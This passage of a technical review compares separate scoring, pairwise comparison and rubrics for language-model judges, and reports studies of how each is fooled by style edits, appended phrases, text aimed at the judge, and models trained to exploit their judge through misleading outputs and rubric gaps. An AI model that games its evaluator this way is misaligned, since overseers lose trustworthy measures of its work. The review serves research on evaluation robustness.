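They tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, along with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On ordinary user questions, repeating the same test changed between 1.8% and 9.3% of the 2026 language models' verdicts, with GPT-6.1 Sol changing least and Claude Haiku 5.5 most. These figures compare two runs with each other, while Yagubyan's compare one run with the majority. Two runs disagree at least as often as one run disagrees with the majority, so these figures should be higher than his. They are lower, which suggests that newer judges are steadier, although his pairs were unusually close and his answer order varied.

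Subtracting the changes that repetition alone produced altered which judges looked robust. The median typed decision model did better than the median 2026 language model in eight of 11 tests on raw changes, but in only three after the subtraction. Scores and comparisons may also differ in noise, so raw flip rates could rank the two formats wrongly.

The results also show which pairs a manipulation affects. In most of the tests on typed decision models, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3% flipped when it had given more than 0.9. These close calls are what a tie band would turn into ties. Other manipulations went further. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, or adding a made-up citation to it, flipped confident verdicts as well, and no reasonable tie band would hide that. (An emotional rewrite may also make an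 answer less clear, so some of those flips could be fair.)

Counting only flipped verdicts misses much of the effect of manipulation, even in direct comparisons. In four of the tests, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as its verdict flipped. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons, so we don't know how the same manipulations would have changed these judges' separate scores.

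### What a fair test would control

A head-to-head test of the two formats needs a neutral edit, because repeating a test on unchanged text measures only the changes that happen without an edit. Lukassen and colleagues included such a control in their test of identity bias. With the typed decision models, notes that gave one of the assistants an identity, such as "refugee", had a median excess of three points. The control, a note calling the assistant a software engineer, had an excess of four. Without the control, the excess of three points might have looked like a small prejudice rather than the effect of adding any note.

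The natural control for style edits is a plain paraphrase by the same model that writes the edits. As a hypothetical example, if paraphrasing the losing answers flipped 25% of comparisons and 7% of score-based rankings, style would account for only 10 points of the original 35% for comparisons and 2 points of the original 9% for rankings.

A paraphrase does not always affect a judge much. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Paraphrasing the reasoning at that step changed their accuracy by 1.4 and 0.35 points, too little to distinguish from chance. However, that task is very different from choosing between answers. Accuracy can also stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions, so a control for flip rates has to count the changed verdicts.

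The experimenter should also edit the winning answers, because editing only the losers can't show whether the judge favors assertive answers or reacts to any change. If making winners more assertive flips about as many verdicts as making losers more assertive, the judge is reacting to any change and doesn't particularly favor assertiveness.

The two formats also need equal tie rates. The experimenter can force a choice in both, using probability-weighted scores so that exact ties almost never occur. Alternatively, the experimenter can add a tie band to comparison, for example by treating an averaged probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as a tie, and adjust its width until both formats tie equally often on unedited answers. The band must stay fixed when judging the edited answers, or the adjustment could hide the effect being measured. Even if the totals match, the same pairs may not tie in both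 formats, so the report should still list wins, ties and losses before and after the edit.

Finally, the formats should be equally accurate on clean answers, because a judge that gives every answer a 6 never flips but is useless. Many of the judges that Alali and colleagues tested did give every reply the same score. *Peering Through Preferences* found that, even without manipulation, preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagreed 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators.

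The simplest way to equalise accuracy is to keep only the pairs that both formats judged correctly before the edit. If the experimenter then edits the worse answer in each pair, every flip is an error. These pairs will tend to be the easier ones, so both formats will probably flip less often than in practice. To keep the hard pairs, an experimenter could instead try different prompts until the two formats are about equally accurate on the whole set.

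Tripathi and colleagues could meet two of these conditions without running the judges again. If they kept the probabilities behind each score and verdict, they could recompute both flip rates at equal tie rates. They could also use the human labels in MT-Bench to select the pairs that both formats judged correctly. The neutral edits and the edits to winning answers would need new runs.

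## Does the kind of manipulation decide which format holds up?

In tests that compared the two formats directly, scoring answers one at a time held up better against style edits and polished wrong answers, while comparing them in pairs held up better against appended phrases. Both results can be right, because a judge that resists one manipulation may still be vulnerable to another. But the tests differed in their judges, prompts and measures of success, any of which could have led to the different results.

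Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tried 15 manipulations across the two formats. They had a small model write deliberately poor answers and measured how often each manipulation made judges overrate them. On machine translation, the most effective manipulation succeeded 94.55% of the time when judges scored the answer alone. When judges compared the answer with a good reference, they failed to choose the reference 51.06% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that comparison gives partial protection.

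These percentages count different things, though. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the manipulation, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the answer's quality on a separate automatic measure from 0 to 1. A manipulation succeeds against scoring if

$$0.1\,(s' - s) - (e' - e) > 0.$$

When answers are scored one at a time, manipulation counts as a success if the score rises from 2 to 3 while measured quality stays the same, even if the reference answer would score 9. It also counts if the score stays the same while measured quality falls. In a comparison, the poor answer has to overtake the reference, which is much harder. But the pairwise figure of 51% includes mistakes the judge would have made without manipulation. Each pair runs in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail exactly half the time, and position bias could account for much of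 that figure. A fairer test would also score the reference and count how often the poor answer overtakes it in each format.

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) raised grades in both formats by changing only the style of the answers. Their results don't show which format is harder to manipulate either, because the two formats use different scales. Answers scored one at a time get 1 to 9, while compared answers get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or between −2 and +2 on a benchmark with five possible verdicts. Converting the scores to the same range wouldn't make them comparable. On the win-or-lose scale, a slight improvement can move an answer from the lowest score to the highest by turning a narrow loss into a win, but even a large improvement adds nothing if the answer was already winning.

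The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones, and also includes experiments on a single format. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, summarises two of those single-format experiments.

| Manipulation | Judges | Separate scores | Comparisons | Which held up better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style edits to the losing answer (Tripathi and colleagues) | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, 3B to 72B | 9% of rankings flipped | 35% of verdicts flipped | Scores, though ties may explain part of the gap |
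| Confident tone on answers that break formatting rules (Tripathi and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B | Accuracy barely changed | Accuracy fell sharply | Scores |
| Polished answers that miss the instruction (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% to 88% accurate | 36% to 86% accurate | Scores |
| Short appended phrases (Raina and colleagues) | FlanT5-xl | Average rank out of 16 improved from 8.50 to 1.03 | Improved from 8.50 to 6.97 at best | Comparisons |
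| Text aimed at the judge, strongest of 15 kinds (Li and colleagues) | Four language models | 94.55% success | 51.06% success | Unclear, because success means different things |
| Restyling (Yang and colleagues) | Five, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grades rose | Grades rose | Unclear, because the scales differ |
| Misleading outputs that a model learned in training (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) | Qwen3 4B for scores, GPT-4.1 for comparisons | Almost the highest possible score | 89.6% on creative writing | Neither |
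| Text tuned against a judge that picks the best answer (Al Masoud and colleagues) | Open models such as Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 89% to 99% success | Unknown |
| Answers with almost no content (Al Masoud and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Claude 4 and others | Judged correct in up to 80% of cases | Not tested | Unknown |
| Emotional tone or a made-up citation (Lukassen and colleagues) | Typed decision models | Not tested | Flipped some confident verdicts | Unknown |

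### Visible contrast and unfamiliar text

A difference in how style edits and appended phrases work could explain the first four rows. Style edits may work through the contrast between two fluent answers, which is absent when the judge scores one answer at a time. Raina and colleagues suggest that appended phrases exploit kinds of text that the judge handles poorly, where some wordings happen to produce a high score. In a comparison, the judge has to weigh that text against an ordinary answer.

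The results on LLMBar's polished wrong answers fit the idea about contrast. So do Wang and colleagues' results on joint scoring, where seeing both answers made judges less accurate on mostly misleading pairs even though they didn't have to pick a winner. The LLMBar pairs built around unhelpful GPT-4 outputs fit less well, because separate scoring gave the GPT judges no advantage there.

Li and colleagues also found large differences between tasks. Averaged over three manipulations and four judges, comparisons failed on 74.0% of code summaries and 69.6% of text summaries, but on only 28% to 31% of questions in logic, mathematics and professional knowledge. They attribute this to the partly subjective judgments that summaries call for, such as how fluent or complete a text is, which make a superficial improvement hard to tell from a real one. This agrees with the idea that contrast matters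 most when neither answer is plainly wrong. But the failure rates include ordinary mistakes, and judges may find summaries harder to compare even without manipulation.

The evidence fits the idea about unfamiliar text less well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to earn high scores from a small judge that saw one answer at a time. They inspected over 100 of its outputs and found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing what the user asked. If the idea were right, placing an ordinary answer beside these outputs should have exposed them. But when GPT-4.1 compared them with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing prompts, the misleading outputs won about 90% of the time, even though the judge, the questions and the format had all changed.

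The trick worked less well on a set of harder prompts, where the model scored 39.1%. But when the researchers trained the same base model against a judge that compared answers, it scored 86.2% on those prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. The two training runs show that a model can learn to exploit either format, but not which is easier to exploit, because the judge that compared answers was larger (8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion).

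Al Masoud and colleagues report a similar result from Shi and colleagues, who tuned text to make a judge select it from a set of answers and succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases. Raina and colleagues also tailored their phrases to comparison, with little success, but they used at most four words and a much weaker search. Seeing an ordinary answer may protect a judge from a short, clumsy phrase but not from text that is better at steering the verdict.

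The restyling results count against the contrast explanation, because style raised scores even when the judge saw only one answer at a time. Contrast may still strengthen the effect of style.

Manipulation may also be harder when the judge compares more answers at once. Li and colleagues had one judge, OpenChat-3.5, choose the best of two to ten answers. The manipulated answer's chance of coming first fell most sharply when the number of answers rose from two to three. Some of that fall would be expected even from a judge choosing at random, whose chance of picking the manipulated answer would drop from a half to a third.

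Joint scoring would test both ideas more directly. If seeing an ordinary answer makes strange text easier to notice, an appended phrase should raise the score less than when the judge sees the answer alone. If contrast strengthens the effect of style, a confident tone should raise the score more. Raina and colleagues tested only the two standard formats, so their results can't separate the effect of seeing another answer from the effect of having to choose between them.

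### Judge strength as a rival explanation

Perhaps the formats differ mainly because weak judges handle pairwise comparison badly. On LLMBar's misleading answers, the advantage of scoring answers separately falls from 16.3 points with GPT-3.5 to 1.9 with GPT-4o. If that trend continued, the format would hardly matter for a strong judge.

But pairwise comparison also loses some of its advantage on ordinary answers. The table uses Jeong and colleagues' results for LLMBar-Adversarial and RewardBench-Chat, both with probability-weighted scores and no ties in the human labels.

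| Judge | Lead of separate scores on misleading answers (points) | Lead of comparisons on ordinary answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 3.6 |

All four judges do better with separate scores on the misleading answers and with comparisons on the ordinary ones. The kind of answer determines which format does better, and the judge's strength affects only the size of the difference, so judge strength can't explain the disagreement by itself.

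Comparison's lead over scoring on ordinary answers may also have shrunk because few mistakes remained. GPT-3.5 made twice as many mistakes when scoring those answers as when comparing them (87 against 43). The ratio did not decline steadily across models: it was 2.7 for GPT-4 and 1.6 for GPT-4o.

Larger judges did not reliably narrow the gap on style edits. In Tripathi and colleagues' results, the gap grew with size among Llama judges and shrank among Qwen judges. Size was also a poor guide to how well judges compared manipulated answers in Li and colleagues' study. On mathematics, comparisons failed 6.8% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% with Mistral-7B, although the two models are about the same size.

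Evidence is mixed on whether more capable judges are harder to manipulate. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study by Maloyan and Namiot in which manipulations succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Li and colleagues, whose judges included GPT-5, found no consistent advantage for stronger models. JudgeLM-13B, a small model trained for judging, had the lowest manipulation success rate, while GPT-4o had the smallest average rise in score. Both measures apply only to scoring answers one at a time, so they don't show whether a stronger judge narrows the gap between formats.

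### Judges that reason before answering

A judge that writes out its reasoning might notice a stray phrase or discount a confident tone. On LLMBar's misleading answers, asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered the accuracy of all four GPT judges but slightly raised that of Claude 3 Haiku (from 40.75% to 41.07%) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 48.59% to 50.47%). Jeong and colleagues did not report the same test for answers scored one at a time. The judges were also ordinary chat models told to explain their verdicts, not models trained to reason at length.

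*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested trained reasoning in both formats. Reasoning made judges more accurate on ordinary answers. When comparing answers in pairs, Qwen3-8B agreed with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, agreement rose to 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it.

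But this accuracy did not make the judges resistant to manipulation. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b because they had learned tricks that also fooled it. This happened with both scores and comparisons, so reasoning did not give either format an advantage. There is less evidence on comparisons, because training with them took about six times as long and the researchers tried only one base model and one size of judge.

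Few of these results come from the newest judges available. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b date from August 2025. The speech study *Louder, Longer, Livelier* used both formats with the newer Gemini 3.1, while Lukassen and colleagues tested language models from 2026, but only on comparisons. Neither study tried appended phrases in both formats, so the evidence for comparison still comes from much older judges than the evidence for scoring.

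### Does the wording of the prompt matter more than the format?

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points in Li and colleagues' experiments. That is larger than the 26-point difference between formats for style edits and the 16-point difference for GPT-3.5 on LLMBar.

However, the 40 points are a maximum, while the 26 points are an average over four judges and three edits. Li and colleagues collected nine templates, and the best and worst of nine will usually be much further apart than two picked at random. If the templates' success rates were normally distributed, the expected gap would be about 2.6 times as large, so a range of 40 points would mean a typical difference of about 15. On this rough estimate, wording matters about as much as format did for GPT-3.5 on LLMBar, and less than format did for style edits.

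The effect of a prompt's wording also depends on the format. When Jeong and colleagues paraphrased GPT-3.5's prompts, separate scores lost 6.27 points and comparisons gained 6.27. These changes average to zero, but together they removed more than three-quarters of the gap between the two formats. An evaluator who tested the new wording on only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

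Scoring and comparing need different instructions, so a study that uses one prompt for each format compares wordings as well as formats. Most head-to-head studies have this problem. Adding more judges doesn't fix it if they all read the same two prompts. Researchers would need to test several prompts for each format and check that the gap between formats is large compared with the differences among prompts.

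Some changes in prompt wording do seem to help. Li and colleagues broke their nine templates into components, such as the judge's role, the criteria and a request to explain the verdict. They varied these one at a time until they found a combination that resisted several manipulations better than any existing template. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge's preferences depend heavily on which pair of answers it sees. This dependence fell substantially when the judge first wrote criteria for the question and then applied them to every pair. Fixed criteria may therefore give pairwise comparison some of the consistency of separate scoring.

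Warning the judge helps much less. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, both prompts told judges to ignore length, but the smaller judges still often preferred the wordier answer in comparisons. Li and colleagues tried marking off the answer from the instructions, repeating the instructions after it, and warning the judge about manipulation. On machine translation, the manipulations' success rate was 1 to 4 points higher with each addition, a difference within the variation between translation directions. In the study of misleading outputs described earlier, the researchers rewrote their judge's prompt several times and eventually added rules against the exact trick their model had learned, but the trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

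## Does a detailed rubric add protection beyond scoring answers separately?

Whether to score answers one at a time and whether to use a rubric are separate choices. An evaluator can ask for a single number with no rubric, or give the judge a rubric and two answers to compare. The tests that favoured separate scores, including the one with the 9% flip rate, varied only the first choice, so they don't show whether a rubric would have made those scores harder to manipulate.

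### How a checklist can block a confident tone

Suppose an answer to the sky question has three paragraphs and explains the blue at noon but not the red at sunset. A judge gives it a holistic score of 5 out of 7. Someone rewrites it in a more confident tone, and the score rises to 6.

With a checklist, the score is the weighted share of items that the answer meets,

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

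where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the item as met and 0 if not. The confident tone can raise this score only if it changes the verdict on at least one item. The table gives invented probabilities that the judge might put on "met", with anything above 0.5 counting as met.

| Item | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses exactly three paragraphs | 0.98 | 0.98 | Met both times |
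| Says that air scatters blue light more than red | 0.95 | 0.97 | Met both times |
| Says why a longer path leaves the light red | 0.20 | 0.30 | Not met either time |
| Shows expertise | 0.45 | 0.60 | Changes to met |

On the first three items alone, the answer scores two out of three both before and after the rewrite. When the fourth item is included, the rewrite raises the score from two out of four to three out of four. "Shows expertise" is so vague that a judge can count a confident tone as evidence for it. "Uses exactly three paragraphs" leaves almost nothing to interpret, and a program could check it without a judge.

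Some of this protection comes from the coarse scale, which works like a tie band. The judge became more favourable on the sunset item, but not by enough to change its verdict. If the probability had started at 0.45, the same increase would have given the answer credit for another item. A fair test of checklists against holistic scores therefore needs equal tie rates, as does a fair test of scoring against comparison.

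A longer checklist also gives a manipulation more chances to work. If a manipulation has an independent 5% chance of changing each of ten unmet items to met, it has a 40% chance of changing at least one, although it raises the total by only half an item on average.

### Whether judges check the answer against each item

A checklist helps only if the judge's verdicts depend on what the answer says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by clinicians. For each item, a model wrote one answer meant to meet it and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

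They also kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the checklist item. The verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. A checklist score from this judge might hardly change after either a manipulation or a real improvement. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the paired answers and the reversed items.

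Stronger judges apply checklists much more accurately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers four of those judges, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Judge | Item verdicts that match the panel: medicine / science (%) | Items credited against the panel's verdict: medicine / science (%) |
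|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 / 93.0 | 4.4 / 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 / 92.1 | 4.8 / 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 / 75.8 | 10.3 / 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 / 67.5 | 37.1 / 31.0 |

All four judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit, which helps a manipulator. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the four, was also too generous in *RealMath-Eval*, where judges marked real students' mathematics with step-by-step rubrics. It differed from the expert mark by at least two points on 64 of the 224 answers. The largest group of these errors contained 26 cases, in which it often gave partial credit for reasoning the student had not supplied. The students weren't trying to fool a language model, so a judge can give undeserved credit without any manipulation.

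### Meeting the checklist while missing the point

An answer about the sky could state both required facts about scattered light and then claim that the sea gives the sky its colour. An accurate judge would still give it full marks if no rubric item penalised false statements. A long answer that buried the explanation under irrelevant facts would get full marks too.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model can learn to exploit such gaps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using the share of checklist items met as the reward. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. During training, they measured what share of the newly credited items all three panel members rejected:

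$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the medical model trained against GPT-4o-mini later lost a quarter of its initial gain, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its own.

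The false credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some of an item's requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Splitting an item such as "explains noon and sunset" into two might prevent some errors of the first kind.

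A stronger judge can't fix a checklist that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the three panel models to choose between answers from the original medical model and the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

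Checklist items that rewarded answers for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that required correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and no-fault items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

However, the judges without the checklist still had detailed instructions. They rated five qualities on scales with written descriptions, and were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect different priorities in the two sets of criteria rather than the absence of a rubric. No human evaluation settled which answers were better, although the large losses in conciseness and accuracy make it plausible that the checklist was rewarding the wrong thing.

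### The order of the options in a rubric

A rubric that describes each score level resembles a multiple-choice question, and judges can favour an option because of where it appears. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models for this bias. Each judge scored the same text ten times on a five-point rubric, with the descriptions in a different order each time. Every score appeared twice in every position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

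The table gives results on SummEval, the set of news summaries that Raina and colleagues also used. The last column shows the change in correlation with human ratings from averaging the ten orders instead of averaging ten runs in the usual order from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Chose the first option (%) | Chose the last option (%) | Change in correlation from varying the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8 | 16.8 | +0.083 |
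| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 21.1 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9 | 23.7 | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4 | 22.9 | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6 | 24.3 | +0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5 | 31.4 | +0.027 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that varying the order helps mainly when the judge is strongly biased. But on SummEval, Gemma-3-27B had the strongest bias and gained less than Qwen3.5-9B, whose bias was much weaker. Removing the bias may be only part of the benefit. Repeated runs in one order give nearly the same whole-number score each time, while averaging over different orders can also separate answers that would otherwise tie.

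When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, the top answer differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias on average, the top answer changed on 21% to 38%. Ties may also explain part of this result. If two answers tied for first place under the usual order, a tiny difference in the averaged scores could change the winner.

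The order of the criteria also affects scores when a judge scores several in one prompt. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points out of 5, and the effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. Telling judges to ignore the order of the score options barely changed the bias from that order. Giving them worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

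Someone writing a manipulated answer usually can't choose the order of the evaluator's rubric, so this bias is mainly a source of error. It can still undermine a comparison between two models if the evaluator changes the rubric's layout between tests. Using several random orders reduces the problem, and for the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten. The rubric's wording also needs care. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that natural-looking edits to a rubric can shift a judge's preferences.

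### How often high scores hide an exploit

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured how easily answers could exploit a rubric. For each criterion, one model wrote answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10. A third model, Mistral Large 3, then checked whether the high-scoring answers violated that purpose, without seeing their scores. An answer counted as a successful exploit if it scored at least 7 and Mistral Large 3 confirmed the violation.

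When judges used rubrics that Roy and colleagues had derived from human preferences, 46.4% of manipulation attempts succeeded. Editing the criteria, for example by stating what the judge should not reward, capping the score of answers with certain faults or splitting a criterion into parts, lowered the success rate to 36.0%. Agreement among judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and accuracy on ordinary preference pairs went from 65.0% to 64.9%. Edits aimed only at preventing exploits lowered the success rate to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

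The checker also made mistakes. People who reviewed a sample of its verdicts agreed with 72.7% of the exploits it had identified. If that figure applies equally before and after the edits, the true success rates would be about 34% and 26%, so the edits would have lowered the rate by about eight percentage points instead of ten.

Precise criteria do not guarantee protection. Roy and colleagues suggest that their original rubrics were easier to exploit than some vaguer ones because specific criteria gave the attacking model a clear target. But among the rubrics they tested, attacks succeeded most often (51.7%) against Inverse CAI, which produced only about three broad criteria. They succeeded least often (29.7%) against Auto-Rubric, whose criteria rarely applied. In one dataset, only 3% of its criteria were relevant to a typical prompt. A criterion that seldom applies may be hard to exploit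 because few answers can score highly on it.

All of these judges had a rubric, so the results show which rubrics are easier to exploit but not whether having a rubric makes a judge harder to manipulate.

### Altered answers under a rubric

The same missing control limits a study of student answers to science questions. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and gave it the question, a reference answer and a rubric. The study then replaced the students' answers with fixed text, such as empty phrases or instructions to the judge, and the judge rejected over 90% of these replacements in every group.

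Deng and colleagues credit the rubric with a strong basic defence, but the reference answer may have provided much of it. The replacements were also easy to reject because they contained no real answer. Raina and colleagues added their phrases to complete summaries and replies, which is a harder case for a judge that scores answers separately. Deng and colleagues did not test anything similar.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy more than any other alteration, including typing errors, while paraphrases had little effect. Some of the lower grades may have been fair, since a careless synonym can change the meaning of a scientific answer.

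More detailed grading categories also made the judge less accurate. It matched the human label 76% of the time with two grades, but only 57% with five. Some decline is inevitable with more options, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge often gave irrelevant answers partial credit, which a choice between correct and incorrect would not allow.

The closest evidence on style edits comes from *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which compared a short, better answer with three versions of a worse one: equally short, longer, and with added formatting. Judgments based on rubrics generally became less accurate when the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, especially on chat and safety questions. One cause is that models often write the rubrics and may include style criteria that have little to do with the user's question. A judge can then apply the rubric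 correctly and still reward the style edit.

### Training against judges with and without rubrics

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether rubrics could stop a model from learning to exploit its judge. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the researchers gave these rubrics to a Qwen3-14B judge that scored answers one at a time without reasoning first.

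The rubrics brought this judge's scores closer to those of gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, they raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3-14B, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 after the researchers had trained the judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b.

The better agreement did not protect the judge during training. Models trained against the judge earned high scores from it, but gpt-oss-120b rated them poorly, much as it had without rubrics. The table summarises the study's set-ups.

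| Format of the training judge | Reasoned first | Had a rubric | What happened to the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | No | No | Ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell as the models exploited their judge |
| Separate scores | No | Yes | Much the same |
| Separate scores | Yes | No | Ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose, with the best model relying on misleading outputs |
| Comparisons | No | No | The model exploited its judge |
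| Comparisons | Yes | No | Ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose, again through misleading outputs |

The researchers tried rubrics only with a judge that scored answers separately and did not reason. A judge that reasons might use a rubric better, because it could check the answer against each criterion before scoring. A rubric might also help more in comparisons, where a second answer can distract the judge.

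Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random rubric items at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. To measure exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. This works only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b had the same weaknesses as the reasoning judges in the table.

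### The experiment that would separate rubric from format

No published experiment seems to have tested scoring and comparison, each with and without a rubric, on the same manipulated answers. The prompts would not be hard to write. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) already uses two comparison prompts, one without a checklist and one with a checklist in which the judge marks both answers on every item and says which is better on each. A full test would add two matching prompts for separate scoring.

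Jeong and colleagues found that, for GPT-3.5 on LLMBar's misleading answers, writing criteria before comparing helped the judge about as much as switching to separate scores. They did not test separate scoring with criteria. If the two benefits simply added up, the combination would be about 70% accurate. If criteria and separate scoring prevent the same mistakes, accuracy would stay close to 54%, and an evaluator with a good rubric would gain little by giving up comparisons.

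## Choosing a format for regression tests

A regression test repeats an evaluation on a new version of a model to check whether the model has become worse. The right format depends on what the team needs to decide. To check whether the new version still meets a standard, such as an average of 6 out of 7 on customer questions, the team needs separate scores. A comparison has no fixed standard, so a new version can beat the last one on most prompts while both fall below the standard. To check whether the new version is better than the last, the team can use either comparisons or the difference between two sets of scores.

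Published procedures follow roughly this division. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases that runs again whenever the model, its prompts or its source documents change. The tests check for violations of absolute standards, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), which concerns fraud and money-laundering investigations, has a panel of judges score outputs against a rubric written by investigators. For narrative tasks with loosely specified criteria, it recommends comparing outputs with the current model's.

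Over a series of releases, both formats can go wrong even if nobody tries to manipulate them.

### How scores lose their meaning

Scores can bunch near the top of the scale. The answers in Yagubyan's test already averaged above 9 out of 10, so even a much better model could have gained less than a point. A decline can also go unnoticed, because if the judge gives every competent answer a 9 or 10, a version that slips from excellent to competent loses very little. Harder prompts leave more room for scores to differ, but the team must then run the old version on them too.

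Replacing the judge causes a larger problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open judges score the same machine learning research proposals. The table gives the results on the main pool. The last two columns show how much of the top-scoring 30% changed, and how much of that change exceeded what rerunning an unchanged judge produced.

| Change of judge | Shift in the average score (standard deviations) | Top 30% that changed (%) | Change beyond an ordinary rerun (points) |
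|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not statistically clear | 39 | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59 | 14 |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a failure that its average does not show. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the defects it listed distinguished flawed proposals from clean ones, so a team that read only its explanations would have missed this failure. The same judge did not have this problem on a set of code reviews.

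Hosted models shift too, and GPT-5.5 scored the same pool 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. If a team's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is a drop of 1.1 points with no change in the answers. Comparing this month's scores with stored scores from the old judge would lead the team to conclude that its model had become much worse.

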